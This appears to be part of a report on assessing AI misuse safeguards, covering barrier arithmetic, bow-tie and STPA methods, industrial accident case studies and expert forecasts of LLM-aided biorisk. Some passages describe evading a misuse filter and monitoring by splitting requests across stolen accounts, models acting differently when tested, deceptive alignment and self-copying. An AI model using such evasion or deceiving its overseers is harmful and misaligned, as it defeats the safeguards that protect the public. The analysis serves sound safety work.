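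The AI company's earlier calculation had the same form. The filter, a misuse classifier, had a probability of failure on demand of 0.1, and account monitoring had a probability of 0.2. This left 0.04 harms a year, below the tolerance of 0.1.

Now suppose half of the people who beat the filter use a technique that also hides them from monitoring. They break the task into harmless-looking questions and ask each one from a different stolen account, so no single request or account looks suspicious. Monitoring still stops 80% of the other half, so it stops only 40% of everyone who beats the filter. The residual risk is now 2 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12 harms a year, which makes the safeguards that passed before inadequate.

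Testing the barriers separately would not reveal this. The filter lets through four of the forty attempts, and monitoring, tested alone, would miss eight. Those eight could include none of the four or all of them, so the two test results fit any residual risk from zero to 0.2. To narrow that range, the company needs a joint test in which people who have beaten the filter then face the monitoring.

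Layer of protection analysis normally deals with dependence by counting a barrier only if it is independent of the others. An analyst who doubted that the monitoring was independent would leave it out and estimate 0.2 harms a year from the filter's effect alone. The rule is too strict if monitoring really stops 40%, but it would have led to the right verdict.

Adding barriers helps little if the same technique gets past all of them. If the company adds a third barrier and then a fourth, each might stop 80% of the remaining attackers who use other techniques, but everyone using the shared technique would still get through.

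| Barriers | Serious harms a year if all are independent | Serious harms a year with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and monitoring | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| With a third barrier | 0.008 | 0.104 |
| With a fourth barrier | 0.0016 | 0.1008 |

Two attempts a year get past every barrier, and they alone cause 0.1 harms a year, so adding more barriers of a similar kind can't bring the risk below the tolerance. An identity check that stopped half of the attackers, but worked equally well against all techniques, would reduce the original 0.12 to 0.06. The better backups on the right side of the bow-tie would do the same, because disguising a request to a model doesn't affect a firm's backups. However, the company can't make other firms keep backups and may not know how many do.

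### Why barriers fail together

In a common-cause failure, several barriers fail for the same reason. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. Its designers had not separated the cables that controlled the reactor's safety systems, so a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems.

The fire reached those cables by accident, whereas an attacker looks for such weaknesses deliberately. Touzet and colleagues describe a phishing detector. Attackers use what they learned from their first hundred failures to design the next attempt. A simple risk model underestimates the chance of an eventual breach because it treats each attack as a separate event with the same chance of success. An attacker who finds that the filter ignores short questions and that monitoring ignores new accounts will exploit both.

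Barriers can also fail together without any such planning. Attackers who reach the monitoring stage have already beaten the filter, so they are likely to be more skilled or persistent than the average attacker. The company may have measured its 80% against average attackers.

A model that behaves differently when it detects a test creates another shared cause. Suppose the model refuses dangerous requests in tests but sometimes answers them in ordinary use, and the company also uses a copy of it to review suspicious accounts. If the copy is stricter in tests too, the measured failure rates of both barriers are too low for the same reason. Even testing the barriers together would miss the problem if the model recognised the test. This matters most for hazards in which the model might work against the barriers.

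Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of one event can depend on whether others have happened. In the example, an analyst would enter a 60% chance that monitoring fails if the filter has failed, instead of a single probability for all circumstances. The network makes the assumption visible, but the 60% still has to come from a joint test or from experts.

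### Missing branches

If a bow-tie diagram omits a path to harm, the risk estimate will be too low and the barriers may not block that path. If the company's diagram left out theft of the model, and theft caused 0.07 serious harms a year, the true total would be 0.11 a year rather than 0.04. The filter and monitoring would not prevent the additional harms, because the thief would run the model on another computer.

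In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice such gaps. They showed college students a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start, with six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems", and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Other groups saw trees with three of the six main branches removed. If the students in these groups had allowed for the missing causes, they would have moved those causes' share into "all other problems".

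| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share expected if people noticed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students mostly gave the missing branches' share to the branches they could see. Without the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief, the average estimate for the battery rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged failures to start less likely overall. A bow-tie with missing causes could therefore make the whole risk look smaller.

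The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. However, the mechanics did adjust more than the students. "Other" should have risen by 38 percentage points among the mechanics and rose by 15.5, about 41% of the correct adjustment, while students who saw the same shortened tree made 16% of theirs. The groups of mechanics were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

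The best remedy for the bias depends on its cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability, ambiguity and credibility as explanations. If missing causes don't come to mind, a company could ask several teams to list causes before any of them sees a diagram. If the categories are ambiguous, clearer labels would help. If people assume a finished-looking tree is complete, the company could tell reviewers that it has removed a branch and ask them to find it.

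These experiments used a machine whose faults mechanics see every week. An AI safety team has far less experience of how its safeguards fail, so it is unlikely to notice more than the mechanics did.

### Bow-ties drawn for AI

Koessler and Schuett's 2023 review was an early proposal for using bow-ties at AI companies. It mentions earlier work by Chin that applied the method to the deployment of a harmful system. In one of the review's examples, users get around rate limits, which cap how much each customer can use a model. They might open several accounts, steal other people's access keys or use one key on many devices. The preventive barriers are authentication, limits tied to internet addresses and a cap on devices per key. If these fail, users might collect enough of the model's answers to train their own model. Automated alerts for unusual traffic, human review and account suspension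 would then limit the damage.

Another of their bow-ties covers a model that copies itself during or after training. Physical access controls appear on both sides of the diagram, to prevent the copying and to limit what follows. An analyst should not count them as two independent barriers, because a weakness that let the model copy itself might also disable the recovery plan.

Koessler and Schuett like bow-ties because they are quick to draw and easy to explain to managers and auditors. They warn that the diagrams show causes as simple chains, often only record what people already know, and could help an attacker who obtained one. The last problem limits outside review, because the diagram that would best show whether the safeguards are adequate also lists their weak points.

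Touzet and colleagues offer a bow-tie whose central event is people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent, a system that acts with little supervision. The causes include rapid self-improvement and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but does not. On the right, as recovery barriers, they put international shutdown protocols, planned incident response and human oversight. Human oversight is an odd choice there, because humans have already lost control by that point. It could count as a recovery barrier only if it used a separate means of control that still worked.

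*The Perils of Agency* (2026) also used bow-ties in interviews with developers of AI agents. The developers chose a risk they had tried to mitigate, put it at the centre of the diagram, and then added causes, the preventive controls they had applied, and consequences. The interviewers asked about the difficulties and trade-offs of the preventive controls. An ordinary bow-tie omits these, although developers facing a deadline may remove a barrier that slows a product down.

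### A bow-tie that gives a 12.8% chance of losing control

A preprint posted in June 2026 assigned probabilities to a bow-tie diagram for human loss of control over advanced AI by 2070. The diagram has six causes, including deceptive alignment and misuse as a weapon, each with two or three preventive barriers. The calculation is the same as in layer of protection analysis. Deceptive alignment, for example, starts with a probability of 20%, and its three barriers fail 60%, 50% and 45% of the time, which leaves 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 2.7%. Adding up all six paths gives about 12.4%. The preprint's simulation, which varied every input within a range, gave a median of 12.8% and a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

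The inputs came from published books, surveys, reports and web pages, without a new expert elicitation. According to the notes, no source directly states the figure or range for 11 of the 17 preventive barrier entries, so these values are the preprint's own inferences. The 60% failure rate for containment rests partly on informal games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tried to persuade a person playing a guard to let an imaginary AI out. Such games are weak evidence of how often a real containment system would fail.

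Some of the other sources estimate the final outcome rather than the step they are cited for. The philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate of existential risk from unaligned AI appears in the notes for both the starting probability of runaway self-improvement and the failure rate of alignment techniques. But anyone who estimates the overall chance of catastrophe has presumably already considered whether safeguards will work. The preprint then treats the similarity between its result and expert estimates as support for the model, but this is not an independent check because estimates of that kind went into the model.

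The interval is much too narrow for such uncertain inputs. The simulation drew each input separately, so high values mostly cancelled out low ones. But the inputs on the left side could well be wrong in the same direction, because they come from overlapping sources and one person's view of AI tends to affect many estimates. If they are all at the low ends of their ranges, the formula gives 4%, and if they are all at the high ends, it gives 30%. In the preprint's sensitivity test, moving only the six starting probabilities together gave results from 8.2% to 17.9%, well outside the 90% interval.

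The model also assumes that barriers fail independently, which is hard to defend for deceptive alignment. An AI that deceived its developers might defeat the training meant to keep it correctable, the tools for inspecting it and the alignment techniques all at once. If those three barriers failed together as often as their individual failure rates allow, that path would contribute 9% instead of 2.7%, and the total would rise from 12.4% to 18.7%. Alignment techniques appear on three of the six paths, but the simulation gave them a separate random failure rate on each.

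The preprint's most reassuring result comes from a misreading of its own formula. It presents an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale as the outcome if humans lose control, and concludes that mitigation works in most scenarios. But the formula already multiplies each consequence by the chance of losing control. Removing that factor gives about 14, which exceeds the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that could happen together. The 1.85 is therefore not evidence that the recovery barriers would work.

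The preprint remains useful because it lists its assumptions, so a critic can replace any of its numbers and recalculate the result, which isn't possible with a bare estimate of 13%. But the preprint is too weak as evidence to show whether the risk is above or below a tolerance of, say, 10%.

### Accidents without a broken barrier

Analysts use a bow-tie to look for barriers that fail, but accidents can also happen when every part works as designed. Suppose the AI company's filter deletes the requests it blocks, and its monitoring team reviews only the requests that the model answered. An attacker whose first fifty requests were blocked would look to the team like a new customer with one innocent question. The filter and the monitoring both work as specified, but together they keep the team from seeing the blocked requests, which are the best evidence of an attack.

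System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the main alternative to bow-ties for problems like this. Analysts map who or what controls each part of a system, what instructions those controllers give and what feedback they receive, rather than drawing chains of causes. Koessler and Schuett explain the method with an aircraft's brakes. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid, such as deaths, and the dangerous states that could lead to them, such as the plane leaving the runway. They then draw the crew, the automatic brakes, the hydraulics and the wheels as a set of control loops.

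For each control action, the analysts ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, take it in the wrong circumstances, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. One dangerous omission is the crew not braking by hand when the automatic brakes aren't slowing the plane enough. The analysts then look for possible causes. For example, the wheel-speed signal may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working, which gives the controllers false information about the plane's speed.

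Touzet and colleagues apply STPA to the release of a language model. In their example, an automated policy checker approves a laboratory protocol because the user has disguised the request, and the human who could overrule the checker acts too late. A bow-tie could include both failures as weak barriers. STPA focuses on how they are connected, including what information the human receives, how quickly it arrives, and whether the checker's approval makes the human less likely to look.

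The method can also trace how people react to a safeguard. Slovic and colleagues note that dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain, so average yearly losses can rise. An AI company that trusts its filter might offer a more capable model to more customers. The filter's failure rate would stay at 10%, but the number of attempts and the damage from each success could both grow. Multiplying failure rates along a fixed path misses these changes unless the analyst also updates the starting figures for attempts and damage.

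STPA's inventors claim that it finds more causes of accidents than other techniques do. Koessler and Schuett report that this advantage is still contested, and that STPA may find different causes rather than additional ones. STPA takes a long time to learn and apply, and it has no single standard procedure. Koessler and Schuett recommend starting with bow-ties and using STPA for the more complex issues, so the AI company could draw the bow-tie first, then use STPA on the connection between its filter and its monitoring. STPA would not show whether monitoring stops 80% or 40% of the people who beat the filter, so the company would still need the joint test.

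## Failures and successes of these methods in other industries

Older industries have had decades to find out whether judgments like these are reliable. Official inquiries have examined some of the failures in enough detail to show whether the fault lay in the method, the numbers and assumptions fed into it, or the organisation that used the result. There is also at least one well-documented success, on the volcanic island of Montserrat, where a panel of experts made forecasts for years and then checked them.

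### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two solid-fuel rockets, letting hot gas escape. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

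People disagreed almost as widely about the main engines, which worked properly on Challenger's last flight:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

NASA defended its optimism about the Shuttle with "engineering judgment" rather than numerical probability, although it had relevant failure data. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets were unmanned, and that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of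 success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

NASA officials' reasoning about the O-rings was just as weak. Gas had eroded the rings on earlier flights, in one case to a depth of one-third of their radius. In a test, a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all. NASA also had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the erosion measurements used to fit it were twice what it predicted.

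The Shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two Shuttles, Challenger and Columbia. If the chance of a loss on each flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of losing at least two was 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as managers claimed, the chance was about one in a million. The engineers' judgment was therefore good, and the organisation failed to act on it. Feynman suggested that managers either exaggerated the Shuttle's safety to protect its funding or sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. A formal elicitation would have recorded the disagreement before the launch, though managers could still have ignored it.

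### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, a pioneering attempt to calculate the risk of nuclear accidents from fault trees and event trees. No commercial reactor had had a core melt, so the team, led by Norman Rasmussen, built its estimate from the failure rates of valves, pumps and other parts, and used expert judgment where it had no data. The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five.

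The NRC later asked seven specialists, including past critics and defenders of the study, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated".

One of their examples concerns common-cause failure. The team wanted to estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which help to shut down a reactor, would all fail. The chance for a single rod was 1 in 10,000. The team calculated a low and a high figure for all three, then took the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product.

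| Assumption | Calculation | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|---|
| The rods fail independently | 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹² |
| When one rod fails, all fail 1% of the time | 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |
| The study's answer | √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) | 10⁻⁹ |
| Ordinary average of the first two rows | (10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁶) / 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The ordinary average is 500 times the study's answer, and the team had no good reason to prefer one kind of average to the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They considered the low figure absurd, yet it greatly lowered the study's answer.

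The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to about a hundred. The reviewers were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study claimed. Other errors made the estimate too high. The team used cautious regulatory assumptions throughout and gave no credit for operators' ability to improvise, which had helped during the Browns Ferry fire. Nobody could weigh these errors against each other, so the reviewers could not say whether the overall estimate was too high or too low.

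They nevertheless judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply it well enough to show that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established. The failures were mainly in the inputs and the statistics. The organisation made them worse with an inadequate peer review and an executive summary that played down the uncertainty. The NRC (1979) responded in January with a policy statement that withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

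The Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, disagreed about the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's results were at most four times too optimistic, and probably quite pessimistic. Then, in March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misread the situation had reduced the emergency cooling.

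Lewis and colleagues cite an estimate by NRC staff that drew on 659 reactor-years of US and foreign experience with this general type of reactor. If the chance of a core melt was 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of at least one in that time was about 3%. At the study's upper bound of 1 in 4,000, it was 15%. One accident isn't enough to establish the true rate, but it makes the claim that the study was pessimistic harder to believe. The study did better at ranking the dangers, having named small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk. The reviewers had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this.

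### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the plane was already flying at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to bring the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. To certify the plane, Boeing had to rate how serious it would be if MCAS activated by mistake. It chose "major", a rating below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" that covers effects such as reduced control or more work for the crew.

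The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that rating after two crashes. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the unwanted movement, correct it with the ordinary controls and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Boeing had pilots try this in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the stabilizer's movement, without the other warnings a real fault would set off.

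In the real accidents, a false sensor reading of the plane's angle activated MCAS, but it also made the captain's control column shake and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few of these pushes, and all 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the crew apparently switched off the electric control of the stabilizer, but by then the plane was hard to hold level. Flight data suggest they switched it back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

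Boeing's assumption that crews could cope with the failure had some support. On the flight before the crash, a different crew flew the Lion Air plane with the same fault, eventually left the electric control off, and landed safely. But a "major" rating is reasonable only if almost every crew can cope. If even one crew in ten lost control, a tenth of these failures would be catastrophic.

The severity rating therefore depended on an unstated probability, the chance that the pilots would fail to respond correctly, which Boeing had in effect set close to zero. A bow-tie diagram would show the pilots' response as a recovery barrier on the right-hand side, and might have prompted somebody to ask what could weaken it. The same false sensor reading that activated MCAS also set off alarms that distracted the pilots, which makes this a common-cause failure.

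The main fault was in the inputs, but the official method allowed it. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly, and it lacked clear instructions for manufacturers to consider several alarms at once. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had warned that there was no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

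### The RAF Nimrod

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). In March 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had completed the Nimrod's safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the aircraft was acceptably safe. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

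Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the Nimrod accident, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the assessors had identified the fire hazard and numbered it H73. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including H73, but the project team still signed off the work. The team later rated H73 "tolerable".

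That rating depended crucially on likelihood. Army Technology reports that the project team's leader told the inquest that the team had graded the explosion "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. On many risk matrices, raising the likelihood by one level can make this difference. On the US military grid shown earlier, moving a catastrophic harm from "improbable" to "remote" raises its priority.

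The team could have used evidence instead of guessing, but the review found that managers had neither monitored trends in fuel leaks nor analysed past failures of the hot-air ducts. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But as with the AI company's clean record, 30 years without such a fire show only that the rate is probably below one a decade. The RAF had also modified the aircraft for refuelling in the air, which added another fire risk.

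This was mostly an organisational failure. Any competent reader should have rejected a safety case that left so many hazards unresolved, whatever its method.

### Forecasting the Montserrat volcano

The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, began erupting in July 1995. In June 1997 a pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot gas and rock, killed nineteen people. That December, a panel of scientists began formal risk assessments. A committee appointed by the UK government took over in 2003 and usually met every six months.

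Aspinall and Wadge (2015) describe the assessments in *Risk assessment case history*. The scientists reviewed data from the island's observatory, computer models and the behaviour of similar volcanoes. They then gave probabilities for 10 to 30 scenarios, such as a large collapse of the lava dome, usually over the next 12 months. Cooke's Classical Model provided the weights for combining their answers. Analysts put the results into simulations with data on where people lived, and calculated the risk of death for residents of each area and the chance of accidents with many deaths.

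This let the committee estimate the effect of a mitigation directly. In 2003, for example, it compared the risk of mass casualties under the existing evacuation zone with the risk if the authorities extended it. After any significant volcanic event, the scientists also considered the old probabilities out of date and reassessed them.

Aspinall and Wadge compared 110 of the probabilities with what happened, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The panel's 34.1% chance of renewed lava flow, quoted earlier, would score 0.434 if lava flowed and 0.116 if it did not. A baseline forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25 either way. The Brier skill score is one minus the ratio of the panel's score to the baseline's, so it is positive when the panel beats the baseline. For the lava forecast, it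 would be −0.74 if lava flowed and 0.53 if it did not.

Of the 110 probabilities, 75 concerned events that could threaten lives, and the panel had positive skill on 83% of these. That is encouraging, but the figure depends on the baseline, which Aspinall and Wadge describe only as "uninformed". If the baseline were a constant 50%, any forecast on the correct side of 50% would have positive skill. If only one event in ten happened, someone who always said 5% would then have positive skill on 90% of the forecasts, despite giving each disaster that occurred a probability of only 5%. The 83% figure is therefore weak evidence that the panel's probabilities were well calibrated.

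Other evidence also supports the panel. By 2014, no hazard had surprised the scientists or exceeded the size they had allowed for, and the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997. Several flows had travelled towards populated areas and could easily have hurt people if the authorities had not restricted access. However, two-thirds of the population had left the island, so fewer people were in danger. Aspinall and Wadge also concede that few if any decisions about the zones can be traced to specific advice from the committee. Both men worked on the assessments they were evaluating, so an outside evaluation would be stronger evidence.

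The Montserrat scientists had advantages that an AI company may lack. They were predicting a physical process that they could monitor every day, and they learned within a year how accurate their forecasts were. They also did not have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, which would have been difficult because the island had no agreed limit for tolerable volcanic risk.

### Causes that recur

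Low ratings were especially harmful because they reduced the scrutiny that might have shown they were wrong. The "major" rating for MCAS determined the later requirements for its design, procedures and training. The "improbable" grade for the Nimrod fire removed the need for further action. NASA similarly downgraded cracked turbine blades in the Shuttle's engines from a flight-safety problem to a maintenance problem. The FAA counted a crack as a failure, but NASA came to count only a completely broken blade. Assessors should therefore demand the strongest evidence for a rating that would end the investigation.

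Some errors came from misjudging people. Boeing expected too much of pilots, while the Reactor Safety Study underestimated operators. In the running example, the 80% success rate for account monitoring also depends on human reviewers. If the company measured it by sending them one suspicious account at a time, it repeated the mistake in Boeing's simulator test, because reviewers may face hundreds of alerts at once in practice.

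Several of the assessors depended on the project they were judging. Boeing assessed its own design for the FAA to review, and the Nimrod project team was responsible for the aircraft whose risks it rated. The arrangement for the Shuttle's flight software was better, because a separate group tested it as a hostile customer would and treated any error as serious. Feynman considered this system excellent and reported that the group had found only about six such errors in all the Shuttle's programming. But an independent adviser is not enough if the project doesn't use the advice properly. The defence research company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, yet the review found that the project team had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit it.

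Missing scenarios mattered less often than one might expect. Boeing overlooked the combination of alarms, and the reactor team may have dismissed fires and earthquakes too quickly. But NASA knew about the eroded O-rings, and the Nimrod's list of hazards included the fire risk. A more complete diagram would not have helped much in either case, because people had already seen the danger and explained it away.

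### Why these cases give no failure rate

Governments hold inquiries after accidents, so the record contains many bad judgments that led to disaster and few that did not. Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about pilots for flight controls on all its models. Most of the judgments based on those assumptions have never led to an inquiry, either because the assumptions were good enough or because a fault that would expose them has not yet occurred. The Reactor Safety Study is a partial exception because the NRC ordered a review of it in response to a controversy rather than an accident, but it too attracted attention because people already suspected a problem.

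Hindsight adds to the difficulty. Once investigators know that a fuel leak destroyed an aircraft, the warning signs are easy to pick out from the hundreds of other hazards on file. To measure how often these methods fail, researchers would have to select a sample of assessments before anyone knew the outcomes, then follow all of them for years. The Montserrat forecasts come closest to this, because the scientists recorded their probabilities in advance and later scored both the successes and the failures.

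## Expert panels on AI risks and safeguards, and how their forecasts scored

Nobody can score forecasts of an AI-enabled catastrophe as the Montserrat scientists scored theirs, because no such catastrophe has happened. But researchers have asked experts to forecast steps towards one, such as when AI models would pass a difficult virology test and how much they would help beginners in a laboratory. Some of those forecasts can now be scored. Models passed the test years earlier than most experts expected, but beginners who used the models succeeded far less often than the experts had predicted.

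### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) is about the risk of biological attacks aided by large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under various assumptions, including thirteen about what LLMs could do.

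| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| Models match a top team of virologists on a test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards | 0.4% |

The test was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. One safeguard was that AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The other was a law requiring companies that sell made-to-order genetic material to check their customers and orders.

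The institute recruited experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a professional research consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. More than half had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity probably worry more about the subject than other biologists do, which could have raised their estimates. But the superforecasters, whom the institute invited for their forecasting records, gave similar answers about the effect of AI.

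In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the annual risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 of them, or about nine-tenths. That share is similar to the filter's 90% success rate in the earlier example, which a company could measure by running attacks against the filter. The 0.4%, however, is the experts' estimate of how likely an epidemic would be in a world with both safeguards, and nobody tested either safeguard to obtain it. The estimate is good evidence that specialists consider these safeguards worth having. A company can't use it to judge whether its own jailbreak defences are adequate, especially since it combines the effect of such defences with that of a law the company doesn't control.

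Conditional forecasts also mix the effect of a change with the effects of other things that are likely to be true if the change happens. The experts had to suppose that models matched top virologists by early 2026. In that case, AI would have advanced faster than most of them expected, and models would probably have gained other dangerous abilities too. Some of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect those abilities. Similarly, governments that required checks on genetic orders might also have invested in detecting outbreaks.

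As with the AI company's clean record, even ten years without such an epidemic would do little to show which of these figures is right.

### The virology test

The institute could check one part of the study much sooner. Most of the panel thought no model would match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. According to TIME, the institute polled the experts between December and February. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested models and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025. Models had probably also reached a second level the institute had asked about, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

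In 2022 the same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists predicted near-term developments and the chance of global catastrophes. On the questions that had come due by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both had also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Superforecasters had given probabilities of 7% to 20% to the results that models achieved on three standard benchmarks, and specialists had given 21% to 44%.

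These scores don't settle the tournament's larger disagreements, because the institute found no relationship between a forecaster's accuracy on the near-term questions and their view of the long-term risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces the tournament's median forecasts of the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. For the years up to 2030, the median was 0.25% among superforecasters and 1.22% among specialists. For the years up to 2100, it was 4% and 10.25%.

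### A laboratory trial that checked the forecasters

A better test of expert judgment came from an experiment on uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a trial by the nonprofit Active Site with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they attempted five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

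The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. Five of the 76 people with only the internet succeeded, as did four of the 77 with language models.

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these results before seeing them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

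| | Internet only | With language models | Difference in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and virologists were furthest away, with biosecurity experts in between. The groups were small, and none of the differences between them that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. But when they repeatedly resampled the answers, the order stayed the same more than three-quarters of the time. The virologists may have forgotten how hard these tasks are for someone who has never done them.

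A judgment about safeguards depends more on uplift than on success rates, and the virologists seem to have forecast uplift better. The ratio between their two medians was 1.3, closer to the result than the superforecasters' 2.0. This comparison is rough, because the ratio of two medians may differ from the ratio a typical forecaster had in mind. But it suggests that the virologists' main mistake was to overestimate beginners rather than AI.

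The trial's designers also overestimated success rates, planning for 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with language models. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.3 implied by the forecasters' medians. The trial therefore can't rule out that language models doubled a beginner's chances. But 27% was far too high, since that rate would have produced about 21 successes among the 77 people with language models, instead of four.

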